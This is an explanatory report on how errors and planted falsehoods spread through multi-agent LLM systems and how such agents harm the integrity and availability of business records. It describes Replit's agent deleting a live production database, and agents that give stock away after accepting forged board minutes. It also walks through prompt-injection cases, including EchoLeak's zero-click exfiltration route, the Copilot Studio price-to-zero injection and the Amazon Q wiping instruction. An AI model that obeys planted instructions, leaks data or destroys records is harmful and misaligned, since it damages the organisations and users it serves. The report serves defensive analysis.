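In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues found that errors became smaller as they passed along a chain of agents. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, and scored all 1,250 responses. The agents ran on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct, and wrote about ten encyclopedic topics, such as photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. The first agent answered a prompt, and each later agent received the prompt and all the earlier answers before writing its own.

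The researchers split each response into individual factual claims. They compared each claim with reference facts, had a language model judge it, and combined the results into a hallucination score between 0 and 1, where lower is better. This score is not the share of claims that were false. In the three-agent chains, the first agents had a hallucination score of 0.422 and a separately measured factual accuracy of 0.789.

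The hallucination score had fallen to 0.272 by the third agent. The amplification factor, which is the final score divided by the first, was 0.64, and a factor below one means that the error shrank. In the two-agent chains, the score fell from 0.413 to 0.345, a factor of 0.84.

The researchers also matched claims in each answer to the closest claims in the next to see what happened to them. The outcomes below are averaged over the two handovers.

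| What the next agent did with the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected it | 35.2% |
| Left the hallucination in place | 21.3% |
| Weakened it | 19.4% |
| Deleted it | 11.4% |
| Amplified it | 7.3% |
| Distorted or removed a claim that had been correct | 3.8% |
| Changed its meaning in some other way | 1.6% |

Correction was almost five times as common as amplification. The amplification rate fell from 8.9% at the first handover to 5.6% at the second.

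Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 across the three agents. Jamshidi and colleagues interpret this as a side effect of correction, since agents that remove doubtful claims can also remove true ones.

### How much of the improvement came from the chain

Another possible explanation for the results is that the third model simply scores better than the first. GPT-5.3's average hallucination score in the main experiment was 0.417564, which matches the average for all first agents to six decimal places. LLaMA's average, 0.272413, matches the average for all third agents equally closely. GPT-5.3 probably always went first and LLaMA third. If so, the main experiment cannot separate the effect of reviewing earlier answers from the difference between the models.

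Jamshidi and colleagues ran a separate test with the three models in all six possible orders. The final scores depended mainly on which model went last.

| Last model | Final hallucination score | Final factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.263–0.271 | 0.769–0.772 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286–0.304 | 0.776–0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326–0.338 | 0.789–0.791 |

Some of the improvement still seems to come from the chain. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 as the first agent but scored 0.326 to 0.338 as the last, apparently because it had seen two earlier answers. Its score fell by almost 0.09, compared with 0.15 in the main three-agent chains. This suggests that the chain produced a little over half of the reported improvement and the choice of last model produced the rest. The estimate is rough because it compares two different sets of runs.

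The loss of accuracy may also have more to do with the models than with the number of agents. GPT-5.3's accuracy was about 0.792 when it went first and almost the same when it went last. The lower figure of about 0.77 appeared when LLaMA went last. The claimed trade-off between removing hallucinations and preserving facts is therefore less certain than the main results suggest.

The scoring method also affects the result. Jamshidi and colleagues report that the final hallucination score rose from 0.272 to 0.338 when they stopped splitting responses into individual claims. They describe this splitting as part of the measurement, so the responses themselves may have been no worse. The 0.066 increase is nearly as large as the average change at each handover (0.072).

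Finally, the tasks made correction relatively easy. All three models had presumably learned about photosynthesis in training, so a later agent could recognise a false claim about it without looking anything up, which it could not do with a supplier's current bank account. The agents used no tools, took no actions and faced no attacker. The paper also announces tests with five and seven agents and with planted errors, but it reports no results from them. The experiment is good evidence that errors don't always grow as they pass between agents, but it provides little evidence about how errors would behave in an accounts department.

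### What happens when agents carry out tasks

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Google, tested tool-using agents across 260 combinations of model, task and architecture. The tasks included financial analysis, office work, software repair and planning in Minecraft. Every architecture had the same tools and a matched computing budget, so a team of agents could not do better simply by using more computation.

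Kim and colleagues report error amplification factors ranging from 4.4 for agents with a central orchestrator to 17.2 for agents working independently. They define the factor as the extra computing work caused by coordination failures, which they estimated from the text the agents generated. The factor does not measure the increase in the number of wrong results, and the effect on results was much smaller.

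| Architecture | How the agents work together | Amplification factor (extra work) | Tasks failed | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | 1.0 | 53.4% | 1.00 |
| Independent | Each reports to a program that joins the results without comparing them | 17.2 | 63.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | All the agents debate with each other | 7.8 | 52.3% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs agents that can also exchange messages | 5.1 | 54.8% | 1.03 |
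| Centralised | An orchestrator directs and checks the others | 4.4 | 53.7% | 1.01 |

The last two columns follow from the average success rates that Kim and colleagues report. Their own estimate of the increase in failures, roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times, is higher than most of these ratios but still far below 17.2. A seventeenfold increase was impossible because a single agent already failed more than half the tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have had only 1.9 times as many failures.

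*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a more general limit. If *n* agents each handle a separate part of a task, each makes an error with probability *p*, and one bad part spoils the result, then

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ *np*

The team's failure rate is therefore at most *n* times the rate for one part. With three agents and *p* = 10%, the team's rate is 27%, or 2.7 times the rate for one part. If an orchestrator catches 60% of the errors, each part has a 4% chance of an uncaught error and the team's failure rate falls to about 12%. The factor of 2.7 exaggerates the disadvantage of using a team, because a single agent would have to do all three parts and could make a mistake in any of them. Under these assumptions, a factor of 17.2 would require at least 18 agents, but Kim and colleagues used at most nine.

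The highest amplification factor is also a poor example of errors passing between agents, because the independent agents never communicate. One agent's error can spoil the combined result, but it cannot mislead the other agents. Kim and colleagues record a coordination failure rate of 0% for this architecture, so it is hard to see how coordination failures created so much extra work. The amplification factor had no significant effect of its own in their statistical model of success rates, but the model could not test it in much detail because the factor has only one value for each architecture.

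Multi-agent systems in which an orchestrator or other agents checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent. The reduction reached 31.4% in financial analysis, where the agents produced structured numbers that were easier to verify. Agents that worked independently made 4.6% more errors than a single agent.

Systems that made fewer factual errors did not always complete more tasks. Central orchestration raised the success rate in financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1%, because several agents could research different parts of a company at once. In Minecraft planning it lowered the success rate from 56.8% to 28.2%, because the tasks needed only a short sequence of steps and the agents used up their budget dividing the work unnecessarily and reporting to each other. On office tasks, which are closest to invoice processing, the single agent succeeded 62.9% of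 the time, the centralised team 62.1% and the decentralised team 66.4%.

Adding connections between agents sometimes introduced errors. Rounding and unit conversion mistakes built up in 26.4% of cases in the hybrid architecture, compared with 20.9% to 24.1% with a single agent and 18.3% with a central orchestrator. Coordination failures, such as misunderstood messages or conflicting assignments, rose from 1.8% with a central orchestrator to 12.4% in the hybrid.

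Many failures in teams of agents are of this second kind and begin without a false statement. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025, lists 14 ways such systems fail. According to Xie and colleagues' summary, it draws on more than 1,600 recorded runs and groups the failures under system design, misalignment between agents, and verification. Weak delegation and ambiguous instructions are recurring causes. An orchestrator that fails to assign the bank-details check may cause a wrong payment even though every agent's statements are true. A team's high failure rate is therefore not evidence of cascading hallucinations unless someone has traced a false claim from one agent to the next.

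### Seeded cascades

A seeded cascade, which starts from a falsehood an attacker planted, combines hijacking and hallucination. The attacker has to get past only one agent and can then exploit the others' trust in it.

Xie and colleagues traced planted falsehoods through six frameworks, software kits for building teams of agents. In LangChain and MetaGPT, the agents worked in a chain. In CrewAI and LangGraph, they worked in a star, with a central agent directing several workers. In AutoGen and CAMEL, they worked in a mesh, broadcasting messages to each other.

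In the first test, the researchers gave the entry agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. They counted the agents that repeated or relied on the notice, excluding any that rejected it. In five of the six frameworks, the error eventually reached every agent, including in teams with a reviewer or quality-assurance role. It spread one agent at a time in chain layouts and reached all the workers at once in star layouts.

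This result probably overstates how easily an ordinary hallucination spreads, because the researchers put the notice in the entry agent's system-level instructions, which an agent has good reason to trust. They did this to give every framework the same starting error, so the test shows what a team does once its first agent accepts a falsehood, but not how often the first agent would accept one.

The second test was closer to an attack. The researchers inserted false claims through ordinary messages while the teams worked on data analysis, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They stated some claims plainly and presented others as company policy or an urgent security fix. They counted an attack as successful if the false claim reached the team's final output.

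| Framework | Plain claim | Presented as company policy | Presented as a security fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 0–3.3% | 31.7–51.7% | 33.3–46.7% |
| The other five | 0–46.7% | 85–100% | 76.7–100% |

The ranges cover the three kinds of task. Plain claims almost always failed in most settings, but the 46.7% comes from one framework on the mathematics tasks. Claims that appeared to carry authority usually succeeded. An attacker can therefore raise *q* in the spread model by changing how a claim is presented, so *q* is not a fixed property of an agent.

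These success rates are much higher than the 0.5% to 8.5% in Gray Swan's competition, but attackers there had to cause a harmful action and usually conceal it, while Xie and colleagues only required a false statement in the final output. No money moved and no agent altered a business record, so the rates measure how often falsehoods spread but not how much damage they would do.

The two star-shaped frameworks also gave very different results. Presenting a claim as company policy worked every time in LangGraph but in at most 51.7% of tasks in CrewAI. Xie and colleagues attribute such differences to how each framework routes and reuses messages. Knowing which agents are connected is therefore not enough to predict how far an error will travel.

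### Where the error starts

In the star-shaped teams, how far a falsehood spread depended heavily on which agent was misled first. A falsehood planted in the central agent reached 100% of the team in both frameworks. When it was planted in a worker, the infection rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. A worker's error could spread only if the central agent accepted it first.

An orchestrator can therefore contain errors or spread them. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, it checked the workers' results and reduced factual errors. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, it passed its own error to every other agent. This difference is especially important for security because an attacker can choose where to start. In a LangGraph team with one central agent and four workers, the measured rates give an average infection rate of about 28% if an accidental error is equally likely to start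 with any agent. The rate is 100% if an attacker can reach the central agent and starts there.

An attacker may be able to reach the central agent without breaking into anything. If a company's orchestrator reads incoming mail to decide which agent should handle each message, anyone who knows the address can send text to the most influential agent. If a worker agent read the mail instead and passed on only the invoice number and amount, the orchestrator would receive much less of the sender's text, although those two values could still be false.

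Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to remove over time because later work builds on them. When they corrected a false claim at step 2, it had already affected 1.0 rounds of work, compared with 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. These figures show how the cleanup grows, but they do not prove that agents become harder to correct, since a later correction almost always comes after more work has been affected. If the invoice company corrects a supplier number after three other agents have used it, someone has to find and check the work of all three.

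### Why some agents correct an error and others pass it on

A second agent is most useful when it has evidence that the first one lacked or misread. Jamshidi and colleagues' agents could draw such evidence from their knowledge of science and history. In Xie and colleagues' first test, the false claim was a notice about one project's data source, which general knowledge could not confirm or refute. This difference probably explains much of the gap between their results, although the two studies also used different models, tasks and scoring methods.

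A second agent catches more errors when it checks the evidence independently. Suppose two agents each miss 20% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss an error only 4% of the time. If the second agent reads only the first one's summary, it can't tell that the first misread a scan, and close to 20% of errors still get through. Two agents that use the same model and read the same scan will usually both miss between 4% and 20% of errors, because whatever confused one may also confuse the other.

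Agreement between agents is an unreliable sign of accuracy. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, agents often agreed completely on a falsehood, and a company that investigated only disagreements would have missed those cases. Disagreement can still be a useful warning. Kim and colleagues found more contradiction between agents in failed runs than in successful ones, with medians of 8.1% and 2.3% of the text.

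Deference can make review ineffective. In three of the frameworks, Xie and colleagues had agents review and revise their own output before sending it. When the planted claim appeared authoritative, it still reached the final output in more than 80% of the runs. The agents had another chance to question the claim during review, but no new information about whether it was true. Agents might defer similarly to an accidental hallucination if it were presented as a specialised agent's finding, but these experiments did not measure that.

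The agent also needs access to the right evidence, which the invoice company's permissions limit. Its payment agent cannot read email, which protects it from hostile instructions but also prevents it from comparing the supplier record with the original invoice. However, it can read past payments, so it could detect that an attacker had changed the account number in the supplier record by comparing it with the one used for the last payment.

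The same comparison would not catch the misread supplier number, because the company may have paid Northgate Brakes many times. The purchase order would reveal the error, but the payment agent cannot read purchase orders. A circuit breaker, which stops a workflow after repeated failures, would not help in either case because every step appears to succeed. To catch the error, the company would have to give the payment agent read access to purchase orders, or have ordinary code compare the supplier numbers before the money is released.

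## From leaked data to false records: harm to integrity

When the invoice company pays the wrong firm, it loses money but reveals no secrets. Most documented attacks on enterprise agents instead take information and leave the records unchanged. The best-known example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their email and files.

### EchoLeak

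Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how it let an outsider steal internal data by sending one email to an employee.

The email contained instructions for Copilot but was worded as an ordinary business request to the recipient, so Microsoft's filter for injected prompts let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the email's instructions, and put sensitive details from those documents into a web address in its answer.

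The attackers got the data out through a link to an outside site. Copilot normally removed such links, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. The attackers made the address point to an image, which the employee's screen would try to load without a click. Another rule allowed images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address passed to it. The request carried the data through that service to the attackers' server. The email also included an instruction to Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

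Aim demonstrated the EchoLeak flaw against a live product and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public announcement. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection used to extract data from an AI system in production. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on the same product, discovered in February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot collect information from the inbox and hide it in a link. The user had to click that link, whereas EchoLeak needed no click.

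### How the official score divides the harm

EchoLeak's entry in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711. Such entries usually carry a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates how easy a flaw is to exploit and how badly it harms each of the three security properties. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, lists two scores for EchoLeak, one from Microsoft and one from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD).

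| Scored by | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Scope | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | High | Low | None | Changed | 9.3 (critical) |
| NVD | High | None | None | Unchanged | 7.5 (high) |

"Changed" scope means the flaw harms something beyond the component that contains it. Both scorers agree that the main harm is disclosure and that work could continue. They disagree about integrity, and the entry does not give Microsoft's reason for rating it low rather than none. Microsoft may have chosen that rating because the attacker controlled part of the answer the employee read.

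Version 3.1 of CVSS, which both scorers used, combines the three ratings as follows:

impact = 1 − (1 − *C*) × (1 − *I*) × (1 − *A*)

Each letter is assigned 0 for no impact, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high. Microsoft's ratings combine to 0.66 and NVD's to 0.56. The rest of the calculation adjusts for scope and adds the ease of attack, which Microsoft and NVD rated the same. Changing one rating at a time shows that integrity accounts for 0.7 points of the difference between the two scores, and scope for the other 1.1.

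The CVSS formula gives confidentiality, integrity and availability equal weight. If a flaw were as easy to exploit as EchoLeak but let a stranger rewrite every record without reading any, it would also score 7.5 under NVD's assumptions. CVSS therefore doesn't explain why people think of attacks on AI mainly as leaks.

### An agent that cannot leak

Five days after the EchoLeak announcement, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) named three agent capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and the ability to communicate externally. EchoLeak used all three, through internal documents, an incoming email and a request for an image.

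leak possible = private data AND untrusted content AND outward channel

This kind of theft requires all three parts of the trifecta, so checking for them is a useful test of a proposed design. The invoice agent fails the test because it can see negotiated prices, reads mail from strangers and sends replies to suppliers.

Suppose the company takes away the agent's ability to send replies. A hostile email can no longer make it send out a price list, so the design now passes. But the white paragraph hidden in the attachment works as well as before. The agent reads it, changes the supplier's bank account and marks the invoice as matched, and the payment agent does the rest. For this attack, the condition is different:

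false record possible = untrusted content AND permission to write

The attacker needs no private data, because the new account number is their own, and no outward channel from the invoice agent, because the money reaches them through the bank. Willison said he was writing about data theft, so this is a limit of the trifecta rather than a mistake in it. A company that used the trifecta as its only test would still approve an agent that can pay an attacker.

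### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta and covers more kinds of harm. It lists three properties:

- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent may have no more than two of these in one session, meaning a run that begins with a fresh prompt. If a task needs all three, a person must approve the agent's actions, or the company must have another reliable way to check them. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

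The important change is that [C] now includes actions that change state, such as editing a record. Blocking the invoice agent from sending mail no longer makes it safe, because it can still edit bank details. The company could limit the agent to mail from trusted senders, deny it access to supplier records, or have an employee approve the changes it proposes. The last option is the most practical for an accounts department, because invoices come from many senders and somebody has to update the records.

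The rule is harder to apply when work passes between agents. If the company splits its invoice agent in two, one agent might read the mail and write the details to an internal queue, while the other uses the queue to update the supplier records. The reader has [A] and [C], and the updater appears to have only [B] and [C] because it reads only internal data. Both agents seem to comply with the rule, but a false account number can still get from an email into the supplier records. Meta says the aim is to stop an attack from completing the path from [A] through [B] to [C], and its example of an internal coding agent filters data by author. By that standard, the queue is untrusted because its contents came from a stranger. The company can apply the rule properly only if it tracks where each value came from.

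Meta says the rule is not sufficient to prevent problems such as agent mistakes and hallucinations. An agent could comply fully with the rule but still misread a supplier number on a genuine invoice and cause the wrong firm to be paid.

### What makes a business record correct

In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) based a security policy on methods accountants had used to keep records correct since long before computers. Most discussions of computer security then concerned disclosure, partly because the US Department of Defense had written its criteria to protect classified information. Clark, a computer scientist, and Wilson, who worked for an accounting firm, argued that integrity was the main concern for a business managing its assets. Their paper prompted a workshop that October. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on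 Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* summarises their complaint that earlier work had favoured confidentiality at the expense of integrity.

Their policy requires well-formed transactions, which means users may change important data only through procedures that keep it consistent. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, every payment out of one account needs a matching entry in another. At the invoice company, a well-formed change of bank details might require a reference to a confirmed request and keep the old account number beside the new one.

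Separation of duties divides an operation among several people. In Clark and Wilson's example of a purchase, one person authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorises payment. Someone who could do all four could order from a firm that does not exist and pay for goods that never arrive, and the books would still balance. When the steps are divided among four people, this fraud requires collusion.

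Balanced books can therefore be wrong, so companies also check their records against outside evidence. For example, an employee counts the stock in the warehouse or compares the ledger with a supplier's statement. Software can check that records agree with one another, but it needs such evidence to establish that they are true.

The policy also affects permissions. An ordinary access check asks whether the invoice agent may update bank details. Clark and Wilson's version names the procedure as well:

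allow(invoice agent, change of account after a confirmed request, supplier's bank details) = yes

The agent then has permission to run one checked procedure on the record, but no general permission to edit it.

Another of their rules requires a procedure that accepts unchecked input to either turn it into valid data or reject it, for every possible input. This is difficult for any agent that reads email. A programmer can write and thoroughly test a form that rejects account numbers of the wrong length, but nobody can certify how a language model that turns emails into database updates will respond to every possible email. Even a very low attack success rate means that some inputs break the rule.

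### One agent that prepares and approves a payment

Suppose the invoice company merges its two agents because it thinks having both is wasteful. The new agent reads an invoice, updates the supplier record, matches the order and sends the money.

The transactions may still be well formed. The bank debits one account and credits another, the ledger records the payment, and the totals agree. But there is no longer any separation of duties, because the same model, working from the same prompt, prepares and approves the payment. If the white paragraph has given it false bank account details, the approval will rely on them too. Prompting the model again as "approver" changes little if it reads the same text.

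Reconciliation also fails if the agent does it alone, because the bank statement and the agent's ledger would both show $18,400 going to the new account. The supplier's own statement would reveal the problem because it would list the bill as unpaid.

Keeping two agents preserves the separation only if the second one makes its own check. Among people, the separation works because each person has their own information and usually something to lose by joining a fraud. Two agents built on the same model lack this independence. If the payment agent accepts the word "matched" without checking it, the first agent is effectively making the decision alone, even though the two have separate logins.

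As in any confused deputy problem, the login, the permission check and the log can all work correctly during such a payment, but none of them verifies whether the supplier really changed banks.

### A travel agent that charged nothing

Tenable, a security company, demonstrated both a data leak and a false record in the same agent. Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets employees without programming skills build agents and connect them to company data. For Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), researchers used it to build an agent that handled travel bookings without human involvement. They filled its records with invented customers and credit card numbers.

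The researchers first used a prompt injection to make the agent list its tools. One tool fetched a single reservation by its number, and they had chosen it over a broader tool so that customers could see only one booking at a time. But the agent could use the tool repeatedly, so when they made a plain request for reservations 23 to 25, it returned all three with the card details.

The agent could also edit reservations so that customers could change their dates or the number of guests. That permission covered the whole record, including the price. The researchers injected another instruction that made the agent change a price from $1,000 to $0.

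In Clark and Wilson's terms, the agent lacked a well-formed transaction. A general tool for updating a record doesn't distinguish between changing the dates and changing the price. These are different business operations, and the company, not the customer, should control the price.

Meta also uses a travel assistant as an example, and recommends that a person confirm every booking or payment. That protects a customer from hostile text on a web page. In Tenable's case the customer was the attacker and would have confirmed a free trip, so the confirmation would have had to come from the company.

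The demonstration used an agent that Tenable had designed itself and involved no real customers or lost income. Tenable also sells a product for securing AI systems. The test shows that a plausible set of permissions can allow both kinds of harm, but companies that compute prices in ordinary code would not be exposed to the second.

### A shop with real money

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office with real goods and money. The agent chose stock, set prices and talked to customers through Slack. Anthropic reported that employees persuaded it to hand out discount codes and give some items away, and that it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. For a time, it also told customers to send payments to an account that it had hallucinated. No attacker had planted the account number,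 but giving it to customers was still an integrity failure.

Later in the year, The Wall Street Journal hosted a version of the shop in its newsroom. This time a second agent, acting as chief executive, was meant to supervise the one running the shop. A reporter forged a document stating that the shop was a public-benefit company, along with minutes of a board meeting that never took place. According to the newspaper, both agents accepted the board's supposed decision to stop charging, and the shop gave away its stock. The supervising agent had no independent way to check whether the board existed.

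The losses in these trials were real but amounted to only hundreds of dollars. Many of the customers were deliberately trying to break the shop, and the models are now old. But accounts departments have always had to deal with forged documents, and a thief using them would try just as hard as those customers did.

### Planted recommendations

False information can also be stored in an assistant's memory, which an accountant would not check. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that it had seen many real attempts by companies to plant lasting recommendations in AI assistants. They used links that open an assistant with a pre-filled prompt, which can combine a harmless request with an instruction to remember a particular company as a preferred source.

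Aviatrix, a cloud-networking company, reports that Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries over 60 days. The companies put the prompts behind buttons offering to summarise a web page. A purchasing manager might press such a button on a supplier's website in March and ask the assistant in June to compare suppliers. If the instruction worked, the comparison would favour that supplier, and the manager would have no reason to connect the two events.

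Because the attempts are real, they are better evidence of attackers' behaviour than a laboratory test, but they are weak evidence of harm. Microsoft notes that the method's effectiveness varies between platforms and has changed over time, and a count of prompts does not measure whether they led to purchases. The companies' aim resembles the manipulation of search results that earlier surveys found on live web pages.

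### Why false records are found late and cost more to repair

A false record does more damage the longer a company uses it. Suppose the supplier in the bank-details attack bills $18,400 every week and calls 20 days after the first missed payment. By then the company has sent the attacker three payments, on days 0, 7 and 14, totaling $55,200. If somebody had compared the records with the supplier's statement before the second payment, the loss would have been $18,400.

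Ordinary monitoring gives little warning, because every step appears to succeed, so the first sign of trouble may be the unpaid supplier's call.

Leaks can also go unnoticed. The 2026 threat analysis that discusses EchoLeak also covers ShadowLeak, a similar attack on a ChatGPT research agent connected to Gmail. The agent sent the stolen data from OpenAI's own servers, so the victim's browser and the company's monitoring tools might have recorded nothing. But an undetected leak leaves the company's records unchanged, so a stolen copy of a price list does not alter the next invoice. A false account number diverts every payment that relies on it until someone discovers the error.

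Repair is more work for the same reason. Restoring last month's supplier file would bring back the correct account number but erase every legitimate change since then. Someone has to establish when the record became false and find the payments, reports and decisions that relied on it. Xie and colleagues saw the same pattern on a small scale in tests of agent teams, where the later an error was corrected, the more work it had already affected.

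A leak can still be worse than a false record. A company can correct a false account number and may recover some of the money, but it can't make a competitor forget its prices. The argument that integrity harm is especially serious applies mainly where other work depends on the record and where the agent's actions, such as bank transfers, are hard to reverse.

### Scoring an agent's risk

CVSS scores don't account for how much freedom the surrounding agent has. OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to add that factor. Huang announced the current draft in March (*OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, 2026).

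The calculation starts from a CVSS score and fills part of the gap between that score and 10. OWASP lists ten factors that can make a flaw more dangerous in an agent, and an assessor scores each as 0, 0.5 or 1. With *F* as their sum, the uplift is:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (*F* / 10) × *T*

*T* depends on whether anyone has used the flaw. It is 1 for a flaw under active attack, 0.97 if there is a working demonstration and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The final score is then:

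AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × *M*

*M* is 1 with weak or no safeguards, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

The invoice agent acts without approval, follows natural-language instructions and has long-term memory, so it could reasonably score 1 on each of those factors. It might score 0.5 for its tools, its use of context, its unpredictability, its incomplete logs and its connection to another agent. It has a fixed identity and cannot modify itself, so it scores 0 on the last two factors, for a total of 5.5. If the flaw that lets planted text change a record had a CVSS score of 6.0, the uplift for the demonstrated attack would be 4 × 0.55 × 0.97, or about 2.1. The AIVSS score would then be 8.1, raising the severity from medium to high.

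This captures something that CVSS misses, but it doesn't measure separation of duties. Merging the invoice and payment agents might raise the tools factor from 0.5 to 1, because the new agent can move money. It would also lower the factor for connections to other agents from 0.5 to 0. The sum would still be 5.5, so only the CVSS score could show any added risk from the merger.

Strong safeguards can also bring the final score below the CVSS score, even though OWASP describes that score as a floor. The formula multiplies the whole total by 0.67 when safeguards are strong, so the invoice agent's 8.1 becomes 5.4, below the 6.0 it started from. No flaw with strong safeguards can score above 6.7, however serious it is. OWASP calls the 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience.

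AIVSS requires scores from CVSS version 4.0, so an assessor cannot enter EchoLeak's 9.3, which comes from an earlier version. Version 4.0 rates harm to the flawed system separately from harm to other systems, which suits a false supplier record that causes another agent to send money. But none of the ten factors covers how much money is at stake, how soon anyone would notice or whether the action can be reversed. OWASP also advises against averaging the scores or reading much into small differences. Manipulation of an agent's goals comes last of ten in the AIVSS list, which is ranked from most to least severe by expert opinion, while agent goal hijack comes first in OWASP's Top 10 for agents.

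### The case for putting leaks first

A sceptic could reply that companies should worry first about leakage, because researchers have repeatedly shown that it happens. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both worked against widely used products, and M365 Copilot has had more disclosure flaws since. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published in June, describes a command injection that let an unauthorised attacker obtain information over a network. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* records another disclosure flaw. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* has continued to cover the pattern, although some of the posts are about new products rather than attacks. The evidence for false records is thinner and more mixed.

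| Case | Property harmed | Kind of evidence | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Confidentiality | Demonstration on a live product, since fixed | None |
| ShadowLeak | Confidentiality | Demonstration on a live product, since fixed | None |
| Copilot Studio travel agent | Confidentiality and integrity | Demonstration on a test agent with invented data | None |
| Office shop | Integrity | Trials with real goods and money | Hundreds of dollars |
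| Planted recommendations | Integrity | Real attempts | Not measured |

The sceptic is right about the number and quality of documented flaws, but leaks do not account for more documented losses than false records do. The only financial loss in the table comes from the shop.

Leaks are also more likely than corrupted records to be found and published. A researcher can prove a leak by receiving the data on their own server, but proving that an agent corrupted a company's accounts requires access to those accounts. When a product such as Copilot discloses data, its maker can issue a CVE number and fix the flaw for every customer at once. A company that mistakenly gives its own agent permission to edit prices has little reason to publish the mistake.

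Controlled tests avoid some of this bias. In the large 2025 competition, indirect injection caused prohibited actions more often than confidentiality breaches. Not all of the prohibited actions were false records, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that agents are harder to push into a wrong action than into a leak.

A company's better guide is what its agent is allowed to do. For an assistant that only searches files and answers questions, leaks deserve most of the attention. At the invoice company, false records deserve more, because the agent can change suppliers' bank details, which already appear on every bill the suppliers send.

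## Deleted data, endless loops and halted work: harm to availability

When an agent harms availability, work stops, and at the invoice company even honest suppliers go unpaid. A false record, by contrast, can make the company lose money while both its agents keep working. An agent can harm availability in four ways.

- **Destruction:** an agent deletes data or infrastructure, such as the supplier file that the payment agent needs.
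- **Exhaustion:** an agent repeats itself or does needless work until it uses up the time, money or quota (the number of requests an outside service will accept).
- **Blocking:** agents wait for each other or refuse each other's requests.
- **Shutdown:** the company switches off an agent that still runs, because nobody trusts it or its records any more.

An attacker can cause any of these, but so can an ordinary mistake.

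### A wiping instruction in Amazon's coding assistant

Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant that developers install as an extension to the code editor Visual Studio Code. An automated process builds each release of the extension from code in Amazon's public GitHub repository. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that this process used a GitHub access token with too many permissions. An attacker used the token to add malicious code, which the process then included in a release.

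According to Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands*, the code entered the store on 13 July 2025 and reached users in version 1.84.0 four days later. It contained a plain-English instruction for the user's agent to erase files and cloud resources. The agent already had the tools to find and delete files on each computer, so the attacker did not need to write a program to do it.

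Security researchers alerted Amazon on 23 July, and Amazon released a clean version the next day. AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the malicious code from running, so it changed nothing on customers' systems. The attacker told 404 Media that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater" (*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*). SC Media reports the attacker's claim to have made the wiper defective on purpose, as a warning. The syntax error could be that deliberate defect, since such an error is easy to plant. In either case, Amazon's checks had let the code through, and users kept their files because it was faulty.

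stack.watch's *Amazon Q Developer VS Code Extension Code Injection in v1.84.0* lists the official impact as none for confidentiality, low for integrity and none for availability. With the other ratings listed there, the CVSS formula gives a score of 4.0 out of 10. If the instruction had worked, and assessors had rated the harm to integrity and availability as high, the score would have been 7.7. The low score is fair to the code that Amazon released, but a company that ranks past incidents by severity would pass over this one.

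### Replit's deleted database

In the same month, an agent deleted a live database without any attacker involved. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want to an agent. By SaaStr's own account, after nine days the agent deleted a live database with 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

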